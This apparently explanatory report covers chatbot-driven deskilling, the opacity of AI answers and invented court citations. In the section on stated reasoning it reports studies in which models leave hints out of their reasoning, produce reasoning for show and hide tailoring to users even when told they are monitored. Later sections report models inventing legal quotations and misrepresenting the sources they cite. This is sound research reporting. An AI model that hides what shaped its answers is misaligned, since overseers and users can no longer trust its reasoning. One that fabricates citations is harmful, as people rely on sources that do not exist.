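Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the chatbot's users by how they had used it.

| How they used the chatbot | People | Average time | Quiz score |
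|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

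People who asked the chatbot questions in order to understand scored about as well as people without a chatbot, or better. Those who had the chatbot do their checking were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked in order to understand may have been better learners anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the study can't show what people remembered a month later.

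In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a simpler skill in a larger set of experiments. They gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used GPT-5 solved 71% of these last problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked alone. Among the GPT-5 users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

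These people already knew how to work with simple fractions and would not have forgotten how in a quarter of an hour. Some of the loss may have been in willingness to try, because those who had asked for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 7% among people who had worked alone. Nobody lost money for skipping, so the effect might be smaller at work. Self-selection also matters, because people who had the chatbot but chose not to use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it, although the groups had scored about the same on a test beforehand.

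Someone can also finish work without understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Students with the agent produced more accurate games but correctly answered far fewer questions about their own code. With the agent, novices made games as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood their code less well. So an employer who judges staff by their finished work can't tell which of them could check it.

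*Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a study of 69 people aged 10 to 17 in which using a code generator did not harm learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues describe an experiment in which secondary school pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without AI, but a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills they already have comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel, then used it on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the clinics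 introduced it and in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

Before they started using AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The fall of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

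The study is observational, and other things besides the AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the examinations took. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later examinations, below the earlier rate without it, though this gap could be due to chance. Doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

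If the AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more likely explanation than lost skill. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when working without them.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

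| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after starting to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better afterwards than before, so they seem to have neither gained nor lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

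Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a three-year study in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. In a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez looked for direct evidence of skill loss among doctors and found only the Polish study.

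Doctors at the Polish clinics did 47% of the later examinations without AI, so the clinics were in effect already following Hannigan and colleagues' advice about manual work. If the fall was real and the AI caused it, that much manual work did not prevent it. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

Both studies concern detecting shapes on a moving image. A lawyer who lets a chatbot draft contracts may lose the ability to spot a missing clause at a different rate, or may not lose it at all.

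### Which skills are worth keeping

Losing a skill is sometimes harmless. When pocket calculators reached American schools in the 1970s, many people worried about what pupils would stop learning. Hannigan and colleagues point out that these fears faded and that calculators now support much, though not all, of mathematics teaching. Few adults need long division, and practising it takes time they could spend on something else. By the same reasoning, a programmer needn't remember the exact spelling of every command if a chatbot always gets it right.

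Calculator users no longer need long multiplication, but they still need a sense of size to catch errors. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 and sees 3,990 should notice that the answer must be near 400 and that they have pressed an extra key. Chatbots also make mistakes when the user has typed everything correctly, so their users need to be better at catching errors than calculator users do. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect writing code line by line to matter less as AI improves, but think people will still need to read code, find faults and understand the underlying ideas to supervise the AI.

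The value of a checking skill depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Suppose that bankers who get no practice catch 40% of errors instead of 80%. If the bank produces 1,000 analyses a year, 2% of them contain an error and each missed error costs $5,000, the decline in skill costs the bank 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40,000 a year. A $10,000 training programme that prevents the decline is then worth its cost. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the decline costs only $2,000 a year and the programme is no longer worth it, unless the bank expects unfamiliar cases to push the rate up again.

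The harder problem is that people may learn to catch errors only by doing the work that the chatbot has taken over. The programmers without a chatbot became better at finding faults by making their own. Lawyers may likewise learn to recognise bad clauses by drafting some and having a senior colleague send them back. If so, drafting is still worth teaching even if clients stop paying for it. A law firm could let experienced lawyers delegate first drafts, but have trainees write their own and then ask the chatbot to explain where its version differs.

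## Black boxing: using answers without seeing how they were produced

Hannigan and colleagues take the term "black boxing" from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour uses "black box" for a device or finding that works so well that people stop examining it and look only at its inputs and outputs. The book opens in 1985 with a biologist who uses a computer to study DNA and questions neither the machine nor the double helix. It then goes back to when James Watson and Francis Crick were still arguing about the shape of DNA and engineers could not get the computer to run.

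On this account, people stop asking how a chatbot produces its answers because it has worked, as when an office has used one for a year without trouble. This resembles routinisation, but the two can occur separately. A banker who checks every figure in a chatbot's loan analysis is not relying on it out of habit, but may still not know why it recommended approval.

### Four kinds of opacity

*How the machine "thinks"*, by the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning system works. The first is secrecy. Developers rarely publish their training data, and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original. The second is users' lack of training, since most people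 could not read the program even if the developer published it. The third is the model's complexity. An engineer with full access to a language model sees billions of numbers, which do not explain why the model recommended one supplier over another.

Each reason for a model's opacity needs a different remedy. A law or a contract can end secrecy, and a course can teach people to read code, but a large model would still be complex.

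At work, people often can't see what evidence an answer rests on, which is a fourth kind of opacity. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how much notice an employee must give, and it answers "three months". The answer may come from the employee's current contract, an old template or a website about another country's law. To judge it, the manager needs to see the source but doesn't need to understand neural networks. In principle this is the easiest kind of opacity to remove, because the chatbot could display the passage it used.

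Users can try to see how a chatbot produced an answer by reading the reasoning that some models write out first, explanations of the answer, or linked sources. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives three standards for judging an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something, such as decide whether to rely on the answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence.

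### What the stated reasoning leaves out

Nobody can directly compare a model's written reasoning with the calculation that produced its answer. Researchers therefore plant an influence and look for it in the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
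3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges that the answer depends on the hint.

The faithfulness rate is how often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint when the model switches its answer after seeing that hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young collected 10,276 switched answers from 12 models that anyone can download. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. A different method of classifying the same answers gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

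These figures don't show that models became more likely to disclose what influenced their answers between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. To explain the rise, Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the newer definition of an acknowledgement was broader. Some switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since a small change in wording can change a model's answer. In those cases, reasoning that left out the hint would have been accurate.

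Models acknowledged in their reasoning 79.4% of hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those that cited an expert and 35.5% of those that said the model had given the same answer before. The two kinds of hint that the reasoning most often omitted resemble what office workers often write, such as "my boss thinks it's B" or "you told me B yesterday", while workers seldom paste in stolen answer keys.

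Even when a model acknowledges a hint, users may not see the acknowledgement. Young searched for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are also much shorter than the reasoning, so any particular word is less likely to appear in them. A person who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Reading the reasoning as well may still not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that models could settle on an answer early and then go on producing reasoning for show.

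Chatbots that can read a user's email and files may more often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added information about the user's views, either in the user's message or in material that a tool had apparently fetched. Some of this information stated the user's preference outright, while some, such as an email chain, required the model to infer it.

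When an answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

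Coincidence may explain some of the gap. Each question had two sides, and answers matched the preference only 43% to 58% of the time, so some matches were probably coincidences. If information from tools influenced the models less, a larger share of its matches would be coincidences, with no tailoring for the reasoning to mention. The researchers reduced this problem by using only questions on which the model took no firm position without the added information. Even so, when a manager asks a chatbot for a neutral assessment of a reorganisation, complaints about it in their mailbox may influence the answer without appearing in the chatbot's reasoning.

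Stated reasoning is therefore better for finding faults than for ruling them out. A reader can look up a figure in it and find that it is wrong, but the absence of any sign of bias is only weak evidence that the answer is unbiased.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped people spot errors. Palod and colleagues tested this with difficult physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, so that participants could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem. Each group had 25 people. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

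| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Answer and a case for it | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged.

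People clearly accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones only when they were shown the case for and against. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in the share accepted, from 54% to 47%, has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

The better format also depends on how often the chatbot is right. Suppose people behaved the same way with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, those who saw the full reasoning would accept 5.4 wrong answers and reject 22.5 right ones. Those who saw both sides would accept 4.7 wrong answers and reject 29.1 right ones. Seeing both sides would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for a restaurant booking.

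Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said it did for 83% of the one-sided cases and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Yet the one-sided cases had no connection with how R1 reached its answer, because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after being given that answer and told to argue for it.

People may do better with the evidence itself. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open, on the same screen, the two documents the system had used as evidence. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

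Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and neither explanation significantly changed these rates. But participants who were given an explanation read less. In the two groups with one, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without. They seem to have substituted the explanation for some of the reading, with no measurable harm in this case.

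All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never clicked a link. Putting the evidence one click away on the same page probably helped, though the task also drew attention to it. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much having them improved decisions. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and a new problem emerged when some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

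### Answers that invoke sources, and sources that don't support them

In ordinary use, people often get neither documents nor links. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections of real chatbot conversations recorded between 2023 and 2025. They found 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 31.9% of these, the answer referred to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts". Only 1.33% gave a web address.

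The true gap is probably smaller. Biswas and Lin checked a sample of the answers that their software had flagged as invoking authority and found that about 67% did, which would lower the share to around 21%. The saved records may also have lost links that users saw at the time. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in the records contain a web address, although the search service normally shows its sources. But even on the lower estimate, the phrase "studies show" was common, and readers can't check such a claim when no study is cited.

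Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. This figure counts only what they typed to the chatbot, so it misses anyone who looked the claim up elsewhere, and it includes people who merely asked "Are you sure?" In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Users were more likely to be persistently sceptical when they wanted information or technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

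A link lets readers check a claim but doesn't show that the claim is right. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, lists three tests for a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. Recent audits suggest that sources cited by chatbots with web search now fail the second and third tests more often than the first.

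*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, put 11,200 questions from online expert communities to ten models that search the web, and compared 761,495 citations with the linked pages. In 30.6% of cases, the chatbot's sentence misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. In 27.1%, the page was an unsuitable source for the subject, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources but misreported 42.3% of them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misreported only 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. A reader who checks only the name of the website would notice unsuitable sources, Claude Haiku's more common fault, but would miss the misreporting that was more common with GPT-5.

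The sources a chatbot cites often don't support its claims, even when it does more research. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research reports that 14 models wrote with citations. In reports by the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 make up to 150 searches and other tool calls instead of two, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80% to 58%.

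Both audits used a language model as the judge, although people checked samples of its work. Onweller and colleagues also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so they may have counted sentences that the link was never meant to support. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it.

Other audits have found similar problems, though their rates depend on how they treat partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real biomedical papers by three models. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%, while 15.9% of citations were to the wrong paper. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from four chatbots. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part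 in the study, 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems.

At these rates, opening a source is one of the quickest useful checks. Suppose that 30% of citations don't support their claims, that opening one takes $2 worth of time, and that the reader notices 80% of the failures. Under the checking rule, opening a source is worthwhile whenever relying on an unsupported claim would cost more than about $8.

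Even an accurate citation may not reveal where the answer came from. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of AI search, cites research showing that the pages a chatbot visits differ from those it cites. Another chatbot may also have written the cited page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines, and detection software classified about 16% of the distinct sources they cited as AI-generated. The software makes mistakes, and an AI-generated page may be correct, but a reader who treats such a page as independent confirmation may be relying on a second chatbot's unsupported claim.

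### When the result can be checked without the route

None of this matters much if a person can verify an answer without knowing where it came from. Mathematics is the clearest example. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s.

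The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The two look almost the same, but for large tables there are shortcuts for the determinant that don't work for the permanent. The proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so no such shortcut can exist for it.

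Both proofs come in a version for Lean, a program that checks mathematics. An author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language. A small core program then tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the basic axioms and the steps already proved. It rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however fluent the writing or famous the author.

It therefore doesn't matter how the AI found the argument. The theorem would be just as certain if the model had guessed or written misleading reasoning along the way. A proof gives much stronger assurance than software tests because it covers every case the theorem describes. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed faults because their tests covered only some cases.

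People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. Somebody who used them for revenue and costs could prove that revenue minus costs is never below zero, and Lean would rightly accept the proof, even though companies do lose money. For VP ≠ VNP, a specialist has to read the definitions of a calculation and of its size, and confirm that the proof adds no extra assumptions. This is far less work than following the whole argument. People also have to know what the theorem leaves open. Proving VP ≠ VNP does not settle the related and more famous question of whether P equals NP, of which it is an algebraic version.

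A checker doesn't supply understanding either. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding them. A mathematician has to see how a theorem was proved to use the idea behind the proof elsewhere, but an engineer may only need to know that the theorem is true.

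Most knowledge work is harder to check than a formal proof but easier to check than a pure guess. A translator can compare a translation with the original, but a reader given a ten-year forecast of how chatbots will change accounting can verify only the facts it starts from, not the prediction drawn from them. The reader has to judge that prediction by the forecaster's record and the quality of the argument, and a chatbot can write a persuasive argument for either side.

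### Can a good record replace an explanation?

Many philosophers think a good track record can be enough to justify trusting a method. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anybody understood the retina. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek apply this view, called reliabilism, to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They say people can have good grounds for trusting the results if experts have tested the method and it has a history of success.

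The bioethicist Alex John London (2019) makes a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to do so because they had seen that it worked. London argues that demanding an explanation can do harm if it leads doctors to reject a more accurate system.

Critics of reliabilism object that a reliable source does not justify a belief if the person has no reason to think the source is reliable. In *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980), Laurence BonJour imagines Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but BonJour thinks it would be irrational for him to hold that belief. A person who trusts a new chatbot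 because it sounds right is in Norman's position, even if the chatbot is excellent. Somebody who has checked and logged 500 of its answers has evidence of how reliable it is, so the objection supports keeping a record of the chatbot's accuracy rather than examining how it works.

Another difficulty is deciding which track record to judge an answer by. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that any belief comes from many types of process at once, some broad and some narrow. For example, a chatbot's estimate of the size of a Japanese market belongs with all its answers, with its answers about markets, and with its answers about Japanese markets since its last update. The chatbot's reliability may differ for each category. The philosophical problem may have no general solution, but in practice people can use the narrowest category for which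 they have enough checked answers.

The strongest argument for examining how a system produces its answers is that its accuracy can depend on conditions that are about to change. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a simpler system trained on the same data had learned a readable rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. Using it to send them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern in a form nobody could read. Further testing on past patients would only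 have confirmed its accuracy, because those with asthma had already received intensive care.

No modern chatbot has a track record on ten-year forecasts. ChatGPT is four years old, so none of these forecasts has come due, and by the time one does, the developer will have replaced the model that made it many times. An investor can look at how well chatbots forecast a few months ahead, but that is weak evidence of how well they forecast a decade ahead. Opacity is most harmful in cases like this, which supports pairing black boxing with authenticated work.

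### Teaching people how their chatbot works

Hannigan and colleagues propose that organisations require users to learn how their chatbots work. They suggest that each organisation write down how each stage of its own chatbot's development can introduce errors. This addresses users' lack of training, but it can't reveal what a developer keeps secret, make a model less complex or show which document an answer came from.

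General lessons of this kind have not done well in experiments. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), final-year secondary school pupils solved mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. Pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. Reading the text did not significantly reduce this, but it led pupils to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

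This was a single text, and a longer course might work better. The trial of trained doctors in Pakistan can't show whether it would, because it had no untrained group. Studies conflict on whether people's existing knowledge of AI helps. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who knew terms such as "token" were better at resisting the chatbot's errors. But *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) found that people who knew more about AI judged less accurately how well they had done on logic problems with ChatGPT's help.

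General lessons about how language models work might fail because a model produces right and wrong answers by the same process. Knowing that it predicts one token after another doesn't let a reader tell which answers are right. Like a disclaimer, such a lesson can only raise or lower trust in all of the model's answers.

Knowledge of a particular chatbot can better help people judge which of its answers to trust. Customer service staff who learn that their chatbot can read the returns policy but can't see a customer's order know that it may be right about the 30-day limit and is guessing when it says a parcel has arrived. Hannigan and colleagues' proposal includes the chatbot's "task scope", which could cover facts like these. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people relied on a system more appropriately after reading where it tends to fail. This also supports specific instruction,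 although nobody seems to have tested the exact description that Hannigan and colleagues propose.

They add that some opacity can be useful, because it stops people from "gaming or sabotaging the technology for personal gain". If a bank published how its chatbot assesses loan applications, applicants could add phrases that improve their assessment without becoming more likely to repay. This justifies keeping the method from applicants, but not from the bankers who must answer for the decisions. A bank can give its staff and auditors full access, and tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them, without publishing the whole method.

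Secrecy also gives limited protection, since anyone who can use a chatbot often enough can learn what changes its answers. An applicant who gets one decision a year learns slowly, but a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products can ask a thousand questions a day and rewrite its web pages until they appear in the answers. Its customers see only the recommendation and have no comparable way to find out why the chatbot made it.

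## Invented court citations: the four risks in one task, and the rules against them

Invented quotations and citations in court documents show how the four risks combine. Anyone who can open the cited judgment can show that a quotation is false, and judges often explain in their orders how it got into the document.

### The Louisiana brief

In *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, a personal injury case in a federal court in Louisiana, one of the plaintiff's lawyers had Claude write a legal brief. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found quotations that Claude had invented. The lawyer pointed out the errors to Claude, asked it to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), whose title comes from the judge's order of 18 May, quotes this account.

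Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that either did not appear in the rulings cited or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

The clerk had just shown the lawyer that Claude invents quotations, so general ignorance of the tool can't explain the filing. But the lawyer may not have known that a chatbot can replace one invented quotation with another, especially if it doesn't have the text of the ruling. Had he known this, he might have given Claude the rulings or sent the new draft back to the clerk. More legal knowledge would not have helped much, because no lawyer remembers every past ruling, and an invented quotation in the right style looks real until somebody looks it up.

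Miscalibration is easier to establish. The lawyer believed the corrected brief was accurate, although he had just seen evidence that Claude was unreliable at this task. Suppose that looking up the quotations would have taken an hour of his time, worth $300, and would have revealed any false one. At that rate, the fine and the course cost him $1,900. Checking was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a false quotation was above 16%, assuming the court was certain to notice it, or above 32% if the court had only an even chance of noticing. An accurate estimate would probably have been higher than both figures and given him a reason to check, though he could still have ignored it.

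Black boxing played a part too, if the lawyer could not tell whether Claude had consulted the rulings or just rewritten the sentences. A chatbot that showed the original passage beside each quotation would have made the gaps obvious. But that would not have been enough, because nobody looked at the second draft.

Reviewing the final version would have prevented the filing, whatever the lawyer believed about Claude. The office already had a check that worked, but applied it only to the first draft. It is less clear whether this was routinisation, because the order describes a single brief. The lawyer may have skipped a step he normally took, or he may never have had a rule about second drafts.

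Other people have also gone wrong again after their first errors were discovered. In August 2026 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal in London struck a man off the register of foreign lawyers. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, reports that he had used AI again after the initial errors came to light. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the Paris business school HEC, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In a Wisconsin case in the database, a woman without a lawyer had cited non-existent cases, apparently with help from AI. When her opponent pointed this out, she cited eight new cases, four of which the court could not find.

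Black boxing was the main problem in a New York dispute over a trust, which is also in Charlotin's database. In 2024 an expert witness said he had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had asked it or explain its sources and method. The court tried to reproduce his results with Copilot, got different ones and refused to admit the AI-assisted figures. The court could not compare a figure with an original, as it could a quotation, so the expert's inability to explain it mattered much more.

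### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Accuracy is crucial in a legal citation, and a lawyer can easily look one up. Under the framework, this is therefore automated work, and routinisation should be the main risk. Some cases fit this prediction. In Kansas, a judge fined four lawyers a total of $12,000 over briefs that one of them had written with ChatGPT's help. The other three had signed AI-assisted documents without checking them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers from both sides of a case a total of $8,000 and warned against serving as a "rubberstamp" for other lawyers' work.

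But most of the people who file invented citations are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's database on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Somebody who goes to court once has no routine that could lapse, so ignorance is a better explanation, and judges often treat it as one. When a plaintiff without a lawyer cited three non-existent cases in *Dukuray v. Experian* (2024), the court gave a warning but no fine, partly because the plaintiff probably did not know the risks of AI.

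Checking is also harder for these people. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, point out that many American rulings are available only through paid databases. The website CourtListener has a free tool that finds the case a citation refers to. But finding the case does not establish that it supports the argument, as Nadia Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Somebody has to read the case carefully, and a layperson who does may still not know whether it supports the argument.

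Citing a case is therefore automated work for a lawyer but closer to authenticated work for somebody without a lawyer, for whom the answer is just as important and much harder to check. Similarly, the airline and its customer were in different modes in the Air Canada case. The difficulty of checking also depends on where people live. Canadians can more easily find out whether a case exists because CanLII, a free database, covers most Canadian court rulings.

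Lawyers can be ignorant of the tool as well. One of the lawyers in the Mississippi case told the court she did not know that AI could invent cases. Rock Fusco & Connelly's *Federal Judge Penalizes Attorneys for Filing AI-Generated Fake Citations* adds that a bankruptcy court in Louisiana had caught her doing something similar earlier that year, so either she had learned little from the first case or her explanation was untrue.

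Court records can't properly test the framework's prediction, because they rarely show how someone worked before the error. The filings of a lawyer who gradually stopped reading every case, which is routinisation, would look the same as those of a lawyer who had never read them.

### What the growing count can show

Charlotin's database grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to more than 1,200 by April 2026 (KIOS, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*). It reached 1,600 in June (The Straits Times), about 1,800 in July (Blaze News, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

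A running total can only go up, so it is a poor measure of whether the problem is getting worse. The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis that supports this explanation, at least for academic sources.

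Delays in adding decisions to the database may account for part of the fall. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 decisions from earlier years if Charlotin sorts them by decision date. The database contained only about 712 near the end of 2025, so on that assumption Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since, an increase of about a third. A similar increase would raise the third-quarter figure to about 500, more than the first quarter's current total.

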